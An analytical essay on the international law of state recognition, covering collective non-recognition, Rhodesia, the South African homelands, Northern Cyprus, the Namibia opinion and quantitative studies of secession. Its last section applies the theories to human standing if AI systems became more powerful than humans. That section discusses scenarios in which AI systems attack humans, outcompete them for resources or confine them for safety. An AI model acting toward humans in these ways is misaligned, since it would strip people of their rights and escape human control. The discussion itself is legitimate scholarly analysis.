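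This is moderately good evidence for the declaratory theory, but a constitutive writer could reasonably reply that governments trying to persuade others will appeal to shared criteria, whatever they think of their own obligations. They also have little to gain from announcing that an unrecognized neighbour has no rights, and clear statements to that effect are rare. Lansing's advice that Costa Rica's government was "legally nonexistent" for the United States comes close, but he gave it privately to his president, and it concerned a government rather than a state.

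## Collective refusal to recognize

Collective non-recognition is a coordinated refusal by many states, usually through the United Nations, to treat an entity or annexation as lawful. Governments that refuse together usually give a legal reason because they have to agree on a text, while a government that refuses alone seldom gives one. Collective non-recognition is awkward for the declaratory theory, since some of the entities that states refused to recognize in this way had a population, a territory and a working government.

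### From Manchuria to Article 41

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of State, began the modern practice of non-recognition in January 1932, after Japanese troops had destroyed the last Chinese administration in southern Manchuria. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Forbes)*, Stimson (1932) told Japan and China that the United States "cannot admit the legality of any situation de facto" that impaired American treaty rights in China, including rights concerning China's independence and the "open door" for foreign trade. Only in the last clause did he go beyond American interests, refusing to recognize anything brought about by means contrary to the 1928 treaty renouncing war.

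The League of Nations Assembly endorsed this broader principle on 11 March 1932, ten days after the proclamation of Manchukuo. In February 1933 it adopted a report which found that the new state depended on Japanese troops and did not come from a "spontaneous, genuine" independence movement (Papers Past, *Japan in Manchuria*). The League then set up a committee to help its members act together, and invited the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate (League of Nations, 1933). Britain accepted the committee's technical recommendations on matters such as passports, postage and currency (Hansard, 1933). Japan left the League and, despite these measures, held Manchuria until 1945.

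The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts texts for the UN, turned the practice into a general rule in 2001. Article 41 of its articles on state responsibility forbids every state to recognize as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory rule, or to help maintain it. A breach is serious if it involves a gross or systematic failure to meet the obligation. *Particular consequences of a serious breach of an obligation under this chapter*, the commission's commentary published by the UN, quotes Stimson's note but leaves out the words about American treaty rights, so the note reads more like a statement of principle than it was.

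The duty not to recognize also covers acts that imply recognition, and it binds the wrongdoer too. According to the commentary, other states remain bound even if the victim gives in to pressure and accepts its loss.

The articles are not a treaty, so the duty binds states only if it is also customary law. Dawidowicz, in *The Obligation of Non-Recognition of an Unlawful Situation*, accepts that it is, but finds that the practice covers only a few kinds of breach: conquest, apartheid and racial discrimination, denial of self-determination, and violations of basic humanitarian law. This limit makes sense because a state that annexes land claims title to it, which other states can deny, while a state that tortures prisoners usually claims no new right that anyone could refuse to recognize.

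In *The legal relevance of the doctrine of non-recognition*, Moinet doubts that the duty is settled custom. Moinet argues that governments support it in principle, but in long conflicts they gradually validate the unlawful situation when strict refusal would obstruct a peace process. This is a serious objection to the idea that the duty lasts indefinitely. It is a weaker objection to the rule at the start of a crisis, when governments have usually agreed to refuse recognition, as they did when Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and no other government recognized the annexation.

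Many refusals are unrelated to this duty. The Western allies regarded the creation of East Germany as a breach of the 1945 Potsdam agreement, but Ronen points out in *Transition from Illegal Regimes under International Law* that the breach concerned only the parties to that agreement. By contrast, a regime created by breaching a peremptory rule is illegal towards every state.

### Rhodesia

On the four Montevideo criteria alone, Rhodesia had a better claim to statehood in 1965 than the Congo had in 1960. It had more than four million people and the long-settled borders of a British colony. Ian Smith's government, which represented a white minority of about one person in twenty, ran the ministries, the courts and the army. It took no orders from London, but its heavy reliance on South Africa made Rhodesia's independence a little more doubtful.

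The General Assembly acted six days before Smith declared independence, appealing to states not to recognize any government that did not represent the majority. The day after the declaration, the Security Council called on all states not to recognize "this illegal racist minority regime". Dawidowicz describes how the Council then filled in the details. By 1970 it had told UN members to:

- refuse Rhodesian passports, except on humanitarian grounds
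- withdraw consuls and trade representatives
- treat the regime's official acts as legally invalid
- keep it out of international organizations.

No government recognized Rhodesia. South Africa ignored much of what the other measures against it required, as did Portugal until its 1974 revolution, and some trade continued despite economic sanctions. The regime lasted until December 1979, when a British governor took over under a peace settlement. Elections followed, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe in April 1980. Because there had also been a guerrilla war for years, it is difficult to say how much non-recognition contributed to the regime's end.

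Rhodesia is also an imperfect test of whether legality is a condition of statehood, because Britain, the parent state, still claimed title to the territory. A lawyer could object to recognizing Rhodesia on that ground alone.

### The South African homelands

That objection does not apply to the homelands, because the parent state created them. South Africa set aside territories for black ethnic groups and declared four of them independent: Transkei in 1976, Bophuthatswana in 1977, Venda in 1979 and Ciskei in 1981. Black South Africans whom the government assigned to one of these four lost their South African citizenship, even if they lived elsewhere. Prime Minister Hendrik Verwoerd had told parliament in 1963 that separate development was a way to keep South Africa white and preserve white domination.

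Transkei had the best case for statehood. It had around two million inhabitants, a large block of territory on the coast, and its own parliament and administration. It was weakest on independence, since most of its revenue came from South Africa. In 1978 it broke off diplomatic relations with South Africa, the only recognized state that had recognized it, but continued to depend on South African money. Bophuthatswana had a further problem, or at least a serious inconvenience, because its territory consisted of several separate pieces.

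On the day Transkei became independent, the General Assembly declared its independence "invalid" and called on governments to deny it any form of recognition. The Security Council endorsed this in December 1976, after neighbouring Lesotho complained that border posts had been closed to force it to deal with Transkei. The UN later took the same position on the other three homelands and asked states to reject their travel documents. France and Britain had humanitarian reservations about a blanket rejection because the people affected might have no other papers.

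The four homelands received recognition only from South Africa and one another. South Africa reincorporated them in April 1994, when its first constitution for all races came into force.

If a parent state's consent makes statehood easy, as Vidmar argues, something else must explain why other states refused to recognize Transkei after South Africa granted it independence. The UN cited apartheid. But dependence on South Africa would also have been a valid reason to refuse, and British ministers cited it, along with the scattered territory, to justify not recognizing Bophuthatswana. Governments did not have to choose between the two reasons, so even here the evidence that legality is a separate condition of statehood is not clear-cut.

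### Northern Cyprus

Turkish Cypriot leaders declared independence on 15 November 1983, nine years after Turkey's army had occupied the north of Cyprus and most Greek Cypriots there had fled. The new republic had well over 100,000 inhabitants and an elected government, and it controlled more than a third of the island. Talmon, a professor of international law, believes it meets the criteria for statehood. Its independence is clearly open to doubt, however, because Turkey keeps tens of thousands of troops there and provides it with money.

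Three days after the declaration, the Security Council called it legally invalid and asked states to recognize no Cypriot state other than the Republic of Cyprus. It repeated the call in May 1984 and condemned "all secessionist actions". The European Community and the Commonwealth took similar positions.

Turkey is still the only UN member that recognizes Northern Cyprus. Yet Northern Cyprus's leaders have negotiated for decades, under UN auspices, with the government whose territory they claim, and people cross the dividing line daily. The case fits Moinet's description of erosion in one respect, because other governments have learned to tolerate an authority they decline to recognize, but they have not accepted it as a state.

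### Never states, or states without their rights

Lawyers explain these refusals in two ways. One is Crawford's explanation that the entities never became states because they failed a legal condition. In the preface to his book on the creation of states, he argues that international law cannot protect self-determination, basic human rights or the ban on annexation if effectiveness is the only basis for statehood.

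Talmon thinks that entities which other states collectively refused to recognize were, or could be, states denied the rights of statehood. In *The Constitutive Versus the Declaratory Theory of Recognition*, Talmon (2005) asks whether there is really no third option. In *Kollektive Nichtanerkennung illegaler Staaten*, a study of Northern Cyprus, Talmon (2006) concludes that neither theory satisfactorily explains the collective refusal to recognize an entity that meets the criteria for statehood but owes its existence to a breach of a fundamental rule. Under the declaratory theory, such an entity should already have a state's rights, while under the constitutive theory it has none, so a special duty to refuse recognition would deprive it of nothing.

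The third option is to treat refusal as a sanction. Talmon (2008), in *Recognition of states and governments in international law*, says attempts to add legality to the factual criteria for statehood have failed, and cites Rhodesia as a state that others refused to recognize in response to a violation of a fundamental rule.

On the declaratory account, collective refusal to recognize an entity cannot take away its statehood, because statehood depends on the facts. But other governments may withhold embassies, trade agreements and cultural ties, which they have no obligation to provide. English and American courts may also deny the entity a state's privileges, though they often still give effect to its everyday laws.

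Article 41 partly supports Talmon's argument. According to the commission's commentary, the duty applies to a situation "that might otherwise call for recognition", which suggests that the entity would have qualified but for the breach. But the duty also covers annexations, where no new state is in question, so the phrase need not mean that every entity the duty covers is a state.

The UN's wording favours Crawford. The General Assembly called Transkei's independence "invalid", and the Security Council said the same of the Turkish Cypriot declaration, whereas a sanction normally withdraws benefits its target would otherwise have. Talmon's supporters can answer that a government that collects taxes still exists even if a vote invalidates its declaration of independence. This is true of the government, but Crawford regards statehood as a legal status, not just the presence of a government.

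The General Assembly's calls for Britain to use force in Rhodesia if necessary are more telling. It made them in the 1965 resolution adopted before independence and again in 1967. The members who voted for this evidently thought that Britain would be putting down a rebellion in its own colony. If Rhodesia had already become a state by 1967, they were urging one state to attack another. Calling the attack a sanction would not easily justify it, because the commission's own articles exclude the use of force from the countermeasures that states may take.

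Crawford's explanation fits the UN's actions on Rhodesia better than Talmon's does. It also fits the Security Council's position on Cyprus, since the Republic of Cyprus cannot be sovereign over the whole island if the north is another state. Talmon, however, better describes how governments and courts treat such places from day to day, as organized communities that must do without certain privileges.

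Crawford's explanation does not settle who is responsible for wrongs committed in a territory that is governed but is not a state. In 1971 the International Court of Justice said that an occupying state's liability for acts affecting other states depends on physical control of the territory, not on sovereignty or lawful title. Similarly, the European Court of Human Rights has held Turkey responsible for violations in Northern Cyprus.

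### What the Namibia opinion protects

South Africa had administered Namibia, then called South West Africa, under a League of Nations mandate. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal. In its *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971*, the International Court of Justice concluded by 13 votes to 2 that South Africa had to withdraw, and by 11 to 4 that UN members had to avoid any dealings that implied its presence was lawful.

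The judges held that UN members could not make treaties with South Africa where it claimed to act for Namibia, send consuls to Namibia, or enter into economic dealings that might entrench South African authority there. They also held that the illegality of South Africa's presence in Namibia was opposable to all states, including those outside the UN.

But the judges limited the effects of non-recognition on Namibians. In paragraph 125 they said that it should not deprive Namibians of the advantages of international cooperation. South Africa's official acts for Namibia were invalid, except those that other states could not disregard without harming the population, such as recording a birth, a death or a marriage. UN members also had to keep applying certain treaties, such as humanitarian ones, where stopping would hurt the population.

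Without this exception, refusing recognition would harm the victims of South Africa's illegal rule. A Namibian couple married by a South African official would be treated as single abroad, and their child might have no proof of parentage or age. Accepting their marriage and birth certificates would not give South Africa title to Namibia.

The words "such as, for instance" leave the list open, and lawyers have argued ever since about what else belongs on it. Judge Petrén would have confined non-recognition to diplomatic relations and the formal acts and courtesies that normally express recognition, leaving lower-level officials free to cooperate. The European Court of Human Rights has had to decide how far non-recognition extends in Northern Cyprus. In 1996 it held that a Greek Cypriot woman still legally owned her land in Kyrenia, because it refused to accept that the north's constitution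 had taken it. In 2001 it accepted that people might have to try the north's courts before complaining to Strasbourg, because ignoring those courts could harm the inhabitants.

These rulings are compatible because recognizing a birth certificate helps the person named in it and harms no one, while recognizing a title deed in Northern Cyprus may help one family by dispossessing another. Trade is less clear. In 1994 the European Court of Justice held that Britain could not accept Northern Cypriot certificates for citrus fruit and potatoes, and rejected the comparison with Namibia. The ruling surely hurt farmers, but accepting the certificates required cooperation with the unrecognized authorities.

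Article 41 also does not prevent courts from hearing disputes about the territory. In 2020, arbitrators in a case between Ukraine and Russia decided that UN resolutions on Crimea did not stop them from recognizing that a dispute existed over its status. They did not decide which state was right.

### The Baltic states

Refusal to recognize an annexation can also protect a state whose government no longer meets any of the criteria. The Soviet Union occupied Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in June 1940. After elections with a single permitted list, the new parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which admitted all three countries in August. Under the commission's later rule, other states could not have accepted the annexation on the basis of requests obtained this way. It is less certain that this rule already bound states in 1940.

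The United States refused to recognize the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, a policy that EBSCO's *Stimson Doctrine* traces to Stimson's 1932 note. It froze the three countries' assets and continued to accept the diplomats their prewar governments had sent. Some of these missions were still issuing passports half a century later, although the states they represented had no government of their own at home.

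Other governments were less consistent. Britain accepted that the Soviet Union controlled the three Baltic states, but never that its control was lawful. It still used Baltic gold deposited in London to settle claims between Britain and Moscow in the late 1960s, and had to compensate the Baltic states after 1991. Sweden recognized the annexation early. Australia recognized it in 1974, but a new government reversed the decision the following year.

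On the extreme constitutive theory, Latvia ceased to exist as a legal person for Australia in 1974 and existed again in 1975, although its situation had not changed. Declaratory writers avoid this result by holding that unlawful force cannot extinguish a state, whatever foreign governments say. But for 51 years that rule was the only basis for the claim that the three Baltic states still existed, since none of them had effective independence. Without the governments that continued to support this claim, it would have been hard to distinguish the states' survival from their disappearance.

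Although the UN admitted the three Baltic states as new members in September 1991, many governments restored diplomatic relations with them that year instead of recognizing them as new states. Estonia and Latvia likewise treated themselves as the same states that the Soviet Union had occupied, so they restored citizenship to their prewar citizens and those citizens' descendants. Hundreds of thousands of people who had moved there under Soviet rule, or whose parents had, did not receive citizenship automatically.

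## Statistical and comparative studies of who gets recognized

Somaliland controls its territory but has almost no recognition, while many states recognize Palestine even though it has little control over its territory. To find out whether control or recognition matters more in general, political scientists have listed independence movements over long periods and compared those that won recognition with those that did not.

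### Great powers and independence movements

In *Friends in High Places*, Coggins (2011) argued that governments choose which new states to recognize to advance their own interests, and objected that existing explanations of how states emerge looked only at conditions inside the parent state. Coggins tested the argument with data on secessionist movements and great-power recognition from 1931 to 2000. The data include both colonies and breakaway provinces, because a movement counted if it declared independence, lasted at least a week, and had at least 100 people, a flag and a claim to at least 100 square kilometres.

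*How Do States Respond to Secession?* (Coggins, 2017) reports that about two-thirds of the movements that demanded independence between 1931 and 2002 eventually achieved it. That share would probably be much lower if colonies were excluded. Most successful movements did not have to win full control of their territory first. Some defeated their parent state in war, but more combined violence with diplomacy and persuasion.

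In a 2014 book, Coggins estimated how several factors changed the rate at which great powers recognized these movements. The estimates are hazard ratios. Holding the other factors in the model constant, a ratio of 2 means that recognition comes at twice the rate when a factor is present, and a ratio of 0.5 means half the rate.

The poster *Continuous Recognition* (Huddleston 2018) compared these ratios with estimates based on a broader measure. Huddleston reasoned that formal recognition is only the last stage of a long process, so he combined it with UN votes, sanctions, military aid and other decisions into a score of how much each outside power supported each movement. The table gives Coggins's ratios and the direction of Huddleston's results.

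| Factor | Rate of great-power recognition (hazard ratio) | Broader support score |
|---|---|---|
| Another great power has already recognized the movement | 28.16 | No clear effect |
| The region is a unit of an ethnic federation | 5.35 | Lower |
| The separatists have won a war | 5.33 | Higher |
| The outside power faces many separatist challengers at home | 0.76 (not significant) | Slightly higher |
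| The conflict has killed more than 999 people | 0.70 | Higher |
| The outside power and the parent state are both autocracies | 0.20 | Lower |

The largest ratio shows that great powers tend to act together, but not why. They may follow one another, as Coggins argues, or they may all respond to the same event. When a parent state accepts a territory's independence, the great powers often recognize it within days, and whichever acts first will appear to have influenced the others.

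Victory in war raised the rate of recognition more than fivefold, and being a unit of an ethnic federation had a similar effect. The federation estimate probably depends heavily on the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, so it may not apply to a province of a country that is still intact.

Huddleston's results differ on several points. Heavy fighting raised outside support although it lowered the rate of recognition, which is plausible because governments often arm rebels they are not ready to recognize. But this is also a weakness of the score, since a government may arm rebels to hurt a rival and care little whether they establish a state. In the poster, Huddleston also reported that victory in war affected support, but seizing and controlling territory did not.

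Huddleston (2020) found that separatist victory, violence and bad relations with the parent state all raised support, while concern about setting a precedent lowered it. In an earlier work with the same title, from 2018, powers with more separatists at home had seemed slightly more supportive, so conclusions about precedent may depend on how researchers measure that concern.

Coggins concludes that strong states decide the outcome when they agree, and that local politics decides it only when they disagree. Kosovo fits the second claim poorly. Siroky, Popovic and Mirilovic (2021) point out in *Unilateral secession, international recognition, and great power contestation* that the great powers still disagreed about Kosovo after more than ten years. Using a model similar to Coggins's, they found that military ties to the United States made governments more likely to recognize Kosovo and to do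 so sooner. They expected Russian influence to have a weaker, opposite effect.

This study covers only Kosovo, and America's allies had other reasons in common for recognizing it. Many belonged to NATO, which had fought Serbia over Kosovo in 1999. But Kosovo's control of most of its territory had not settled the question of its recognition either, since it still had no seat at the UN.

### Control without recognition

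Other researchers study de facto states, which govern territory but lack general recognition. Mylonas (2019) counted 25 that still existed, more than ten that had disappeared since 1945, and only three that had won recognition. On these figures, fewer than one in ten succeeded, compared with two-thirds of the movements Coggins studied.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers choose their cases. A movement that wins recognition quickly is not unrecognized for long enough to be listed as a de facto state, so the list consists mainly of movements that other governments have declined to accept. These cases show that control is often not enough when the parent state objects, but they cannot show how much control helps independence movements in general.

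Researchers also disagree about which entities belong on such lists. Mylonas counts Bougainville, an autonomous region of Papua New Guinea, as having disappeared, but the De Facto States Research Unit's *Overview of 2025* lists it as still existing. Because there are only three successes, reclassifying one or two cases could change the result considerably. Other scholars can check such choices using the unit's *Dataset on De Facto States (1945-2017)* (2024), which draws on Shpend Kursani's doctoral research.

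Florea (2017) studied why some breakaway territories between 1945 and 2011 survived, others rejoined the parent state, and a few, such as Eritrea, became full states. Four factors explained much of the difference: outside military aid, how the separatists governed, how divided they were, and the influence of people in the parent state's government who could block a change. Florea therefore gives local conditions a larger role than Coggins does. But so few of these territories became full states that any estimate of what leads to statehood must be imprecise.

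### A practice that changed

An average over seventy years can also hide a change in what governments require. *Recognizing States* (Fabry, 2010) traces recognition from the late eighteenth century onwards. In Fabry's account, governments before 1945 usually recognized communities that had become independent by their own efforts, and self-determination meant only that outsiders should not interfere. After 1945, self-determination became a right to outside support, but only for certain peoples, chiefly those in colonies. A colony could then gain recognition even if its government had little control, as the Congo did, while an effective government elsewhere might wait indefinitely.

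This history explains changes that a single ratio cannot, but it relies heavily on the reasons governments gave for their decisions, which they may have chosen afterwards. It also does not measure how often governments followed the principles they stated.

Since 1945, backing from powerful states has predicted recognition better than control has, and it is particularly good at predicting when recognition comes. Control may well have been the better predictor in the nineteenth century, which Coggins's data do not cover.

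### What an entity gains from recognition

*Membership Has Its Privileges* (Fazal and Griffiths, 2014) identifies 403 secessionist movements between 1816 and 2011. Fewer than nine were active in an average year before 1945, compared with 51 afterwards. Fazal and Griffiths argue that independence became more attractive because recognized states now receive more protection and money. But much else changed after 1945, including the collapse of the European empires, and they acknowledge that theirs is "not a systematic empirical study". They contacted as many new states and secessionist movements as they could and interviewed the representatives who replied.

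Their evidence on security is that only two whole states, South Vietnam and Kuwait, ceased to exist through violence after 1945, while 140 were created. The new states were also about a tenth as strong as earlier ones on a standard index of military and economic strength. The index measures shares of a world total, so some of the difference reflects the larger number of states. The count of two also excludes partial losses of territory, such as Ukraine's loss of Crimea.

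Unrecognized entities have survived less well. By Mylonas's count, more than a quarter of the de facto states since 1945 had disappeared by 2019. Nagorno-Karabakh had governed itself for about three decades without recognition from any UN member when Azerbaijan retook it in 2023. Almost all its Armenian inhabitants fled. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of recognition, because de facto states usually begin in conflict with a parent state that wants the land back. Some of those that disappeared, such as Aceh in Indonesia, also ended through a peace settlement rather than conquest.

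*States under stress* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) emphasizes formal recognition in explaining why Lebanon, Syria and Iraq survived wars that might have broken them up. All three were recognized and survived, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of recognition from other causes, such as their neighbours' fear of a wider war.

Fazal and Griffiths report that among 14 states formed after the Cold War that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the average loan was more than $113 million in 2008 dollars. UN agencies typically gave the newest members between $1 million and $6 million in the year after they joined. Eritrea received nearly $45 million within a year of independence, almost 8 percent of its national income.

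Fazal and Griffiths compare the IMF loans with receiving no money, but unrecognized entities may have other sources. Russia, for example, heavily subsidizes Abkhazia. Kosovo joined the IMF in 2009, when many governments still refused to recognize it, so access to these loans depends on IMF membership and does not require universal recognition.

Most of the evidence on trade comes from interviews. Somaliland's representative in the United States said Somaliland had difficulty insuring freight and dealing with foreign banks, partly because it had no internationally recognized central bank. A World Bank agency and a US government agency that insure foreign investments covered only investors working with recognized states. Fazal and Griffiths do not estimate how much trade or investment these obstacles prevent. They also suspect that political leaders gain more from recognition than ordinary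 citizens do, because leaders can divert aid and no longer need to spend as much on defence.

It is less clear whether recognition helps a government to govern. *Perennially Perishable?* measured the internal sovereignty of 26 de facto states from 2001 to 2018, using seven indicators, and reported that partial recognition had a significant influence on it. But a state that recognizes such an entity often also funds and defends it, as Russia does in Abkhazia, so it is hard to separate the effect of recognition from the effect of that support. *Statehood Without Capacity* (2026) recommends measuring recognition and institutional capacity separately, because a government's diplomatic position can improve while its finances, administration and courts do not.

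An experiment can avoid some of these problems by assigning foreign support at random. *Permission to Secede?* (2025) presented Ukrainians with hypothetical scenarios in which foreign powers endorsed the secession of the Donbas, a region partly controlled by Russian-backed separatists. The survey took place before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Endorsements could change popular support for secession, even in a population already affected by war. However, answers to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to whether a secession would succeed.

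### Why the results do not settle the legal dispute

Green (2022), in *Successful Secession and the Value of International Recognition*, notes a strong correlation between recognition and successful secession. Lawyers have two explanations for it. Recognition may help a new state survive politically, or it may legally create the state. Both predict the same correlation. Governments may also recognize a community because it has already succeeded, which Green mentions but sets aside.

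Researchers can also assume one of the theories in the way they classify cases. Green, writing before Israel recognized Somaliland, counts Somaliland as an unsuccessful secession in which no new state arose. A declaratory lawyer would count it as a state that succeeded without recognition, which would weaken the correlation. Coggins avoids this problem by studying recognition itself, but the hazard ratios then show only who gets recognized and when, not what rights a community had before recognition.

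To test the legal theories, researchers would need to record how governments treated communities they had not recognized and what legal reasons the governments gave. Even then, lawyers would have to decide which reasons were sincere.

A rule can also exist while officials apply it selectively. If police mostly stop drivers of old cars, a car's age may predict fines better than its speed does, but the speed limit is still the law. The comparison is imperfect because a legislature sets the speed limit, whereas customary international law depends partly on what states do. If governments consistently ignored the criteria for statehood without giving a legal reason, their conduct would eventually be evidence that no such rule existed.

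In 2008, the United States recognized Kosovo but not Abkhazia and South Ossetia, while Russia did the reverse, and both governments gave legal reasons. In a 2012 paper, Fabry found that the leading recognizing powers took great care to deny that their decisions applied to other secessions, and concluded that there was too little evidence that unilateral secession was becoming legitimate. Stimmer's *A reversal of positions rather than of law* also found that the American and Russian arguments showed respect for international law, although their inconsistency weakened particular rules.

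This is reasonable evidence that both governments thought they had to justify departing from a rule, but weaker evidence that the rule restrained them, because a government can keep making exceptions if it calls each one unique.

### How much discretion powerful states have

Powerful states have the most discretion when a parent state opposes secession. Coggins finds that in these cases outside governments' responses depend more on their own politics than on law, norms or the welfare of the people concerned. But motives are hard to separate. If the United States supports separatists against an authoritarian rival, it may be acting on democratic principle, self-interest or both.

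States can also choose how much support to give short of recognition. Huddleston's poster compares American policy towards four separatist movements in the 1990s, none of which the United States recognized at the time. The United States gave them substantially different levels of support, and its policy became more favorable to Kosovo as the conflict there escalated, years before it formally recognized Kosovo in 2008.

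However, powerful states cannot easily make others follow them. The United States has not secured a UN seat for Kosovo, and only a few states have joined Russia in recognizing Abkhazia. Coggins also finds that strong states often withhold recognition when they expect other strong states to oppose a new member. They are less likely to recognize a territory that crosses several countries' borders or was not already an organized unit.

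A parent state's consent removes most of the difficulty of gaining recognition, since other governments rarely object to a negotiated separation. In Bougainville, 98 percent of voters chose independence in 2019, but the vote was not binding, and Papua New Guinea's parliament had not ratified it by the end of 2025. According to the De Facto States Research Unit, Australia, China and the United States are interested in Bougainville's location and minerals. Bougainville's leaders are aiming for statehood by 1 September 2027 and have warned that they could declare independence without Papua New Guinea's agreement if there is a long delay.

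## Which theory would fit human standing among AI systems

Suppose that AI systems came to hold more power than humans, so that no human government could compel them to do anything. Human claims might bind these systems because humans met some criterion, as the declaratory theory holds for states. Or the claims might count only because the systems chose to honour them, as the constitutive theory would suggest. ("Chose" here describes what a system reliably does, not what it experiences.)

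In this comparison, humans correspond to the community claiming statehood, and the AI systems correspond to the existing states that recognize it or refuse to. Legal personality corresponds to standing, which a party has when others must count its interests and claims. The rights at stake include not being killed, keeping land and property, and having a say in common decisions.

In the closest existing debate, lawyers and philosophers mostly ask whether humans should recognize AI systems as persons. Chesterman's *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) suggests that the question may eventually become "whether they will recognize us".

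### Recognizing AI systems as persons

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, draw a distinction very close to the one between the two theories of statehood. In their terms, the law "constitutes" a corporation, because a legal act brings it into being, but "recognizes" a human being, because she exists before any official registers her and her basic rights rest on facts about her nature. Courts and legislatures that have ruled on AI systems class them as objects. Alexander and colleagues expect this classification to produce incoherent law once people try to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

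Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, explain that a state usually gives a newborn a legal identity by issuing a birth certificate, which acknowledges that she is a person. The state can later withdraw her legal identity without ending her personhood, whereas it can dissolve a company at its discretion. Declaratory lawyers similarly reason that when Suriname withdrew its recognition of Kosovo, it did not change whether Kosovo was a state. But Alexander and Simon accept that a person may be unable to use her rights without a legal identity, because states enforce those rights.

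The paper names sentience and the capacity for self-governance as the criteria writers usually cite for AI systems, and judges that today's language models do not meet the leading criteria. It also argues that the law could require an off-switch even in an AI system with the rights of a natural person. States already restrict people's liberty through quarantine, involuntary commitment and pre-trial detention, and switching a system off is reversible if someone stores its data. Permanently deleting it would be much harder to justify. If AI systems held the power, similar reasoning might let them confine humans for safety while fully recognizing those humans as persons.

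Chesterman separates inherent reasons for granting legal personality, which appeal to moral worth, from instrumental reasons, which appeal to convenience. Whatever the reason, he writes, recognition remains "in the gift of the state". He gives the example of Tommy and Kiko, two chimpanzees whose advocates asked American courts to treat them as legal persons. The judges acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused, reasoning that anyone who holds rights must also bear duties. Critics replied that infants and comatose people have no such duties and are still persons. A powerful AI system could apply a criterion for legal personality just as selectively to humans.

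Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers, often to solve a practical problem, and that there is no underlying fact of personhood to discover. Courts can seize and sell a ship whose owner does not appear, for example, and New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Alexander and colleagues instead interpret suing a ship as a way to reach its absent owners, and the legal person in the river case as an organization with duties concerning the river. As with Somaliland, the two sides largely agree on the facts but classify them according to the theory they already hold.

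Leibo and colleagues stop short of the extreme constitutive theory because they hold that personhood depends on a community's shared norms and that no single member can cancel it. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel defend a similar relational view, in which an entity's moral status depends more on how others relate to it than on its inner properties. Both views would make human standing less secure if AI systems became the dominant members of the community. Leibo and colleagues warn that the bundle of rights humans now hold is "not immutable".

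They describe one way human standing could change. Banking apps already decide whether to accept a customer's claimed identity, and AI systems may increasingly control such checks. Poor people might sell their biometric credentials to AI systems, and others might then trust poor people less. They would find it harder to prove who they were, even though nobody had declared them non-persons.

### What protects human interests

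*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human work. Labour receives about 60 percent of US national income. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Governments have seized property and revoked rights before, but they depended on their citizens, which limited how badly they could treat them without collapsing.

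On this account, humans might remain wealthy but lose control over what the economy produces. In a worse case, AI systems would outcompete humans for land and energy until humans could no longer meet their basic needs. Neither theory of recognition describes this process well, because humans could lose their influence without anyone refusing to recognize them. Similarly, a state can keep its seat at the UN after its government has lost control of the country.

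Chesterman is more hopeful, writing that the circle of legal personality "rarely shrinks". But governments do sometimes remove a legal status that people already have, as South Africa did when it took citizenship away from people it assigned to the homelands. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalls, AI systems may never become more powerful than humans, but this does not affect which theory would fit if they did.

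Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to study conflict between humans and AI systems with different goals. In their example, each side receives 3,000 units of value if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives nothing. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off with peace.

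A legal right not to be deleted might give AI systems a reason to cooperate, but Salib and Goldstein argue that the systems would expect humans to stop honoring it later, because humans would lose whatever the systems gained from it. They propose instead letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. Trade would make both sides richer and give each a reason to keep the peace.

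The objection to burdensome promises also applies to promises that AI systems make to humans. If powerful AI systems promised not to take human land, the burden would fall on them and the benefit would go to humans. Humans would have little reason to believe the promise once they had nothing to offer in return. Salib and Goldstein accept that an extremely powerful system might gain nothing from trade, but they expect humans to remain useful for much longer than many people assume. Even an AI system that was better at every task might prefer to leave some tasks to humans and spend its time on more valuable ones.

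In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) examines when that usefulness would be enough. In his model, humans and AI systems divide a fixed stock of resources. Systems that do not care about humans give up resources only because they would produce less without human cooperation or because humans could damage them if bargaining failed. These two losses, measured as fractions of what the systems could produce with all the resources, set the largest share they would concede.

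Suppose human cooperation is worth 40 percent of that output and humans could destroy another 10 percent. The systems would concede at most half the resources, which could be enough if humans needed 30 percent to live as well as they did before AI. If the two figures fell to 10 and 5 percent, the systems would concede at most 15 percent, which is less than humans need. Being useful is therefore not enough, because human help must also be worth more than the resources humans need.

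Mohseni assumes but does not prove that AI systems will depend less on humans as they become more capable. He allows that AI might make resources so productive that humans need only a small share. Even then, systems that neither needed humans nor cared about them would have no reason to leave them that share.

None of these writers compares human standing with the recognition of states. Salib and Goldstein come closest when they discuss the realist school of international relations, which holds that states follow international law only when they wish to. They reply that companies, judges and police are more responsive to law than states are. They add that a law can help two sides settle on peace by showing each what the other intends, even if it does not change what either stands to gain. Applying the theories of recognition to humans is more speculative than these arguments, because it extends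 a legal debate to a case its participants did not have in mind.

### Standing by meeting a criterion

On a declaratory account, humans would have standing as soon as they met the criterion, and an AI system that ignored their claims would wrong them. The security this gave them would depend on the criterion.

A capability criterion might require the ability to plan, keep agreements or govern a territory. Humans would still meet a fixed threshold however capable AI systems became. But humans could fail the test if it compared them with the most capable systems, or if those systems kept raising the threshold, as Western governments did for China.

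Humans could also lose a capability they have now. If standing required effective control over their own affairs, the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would eventually end human standing. International lawyers avoid this result for states by presuming that an established state survives occupation, and perhaps even the loss of its territory. A similar presumption would help humans, but they would then keep their standing without still meeting the criterion.

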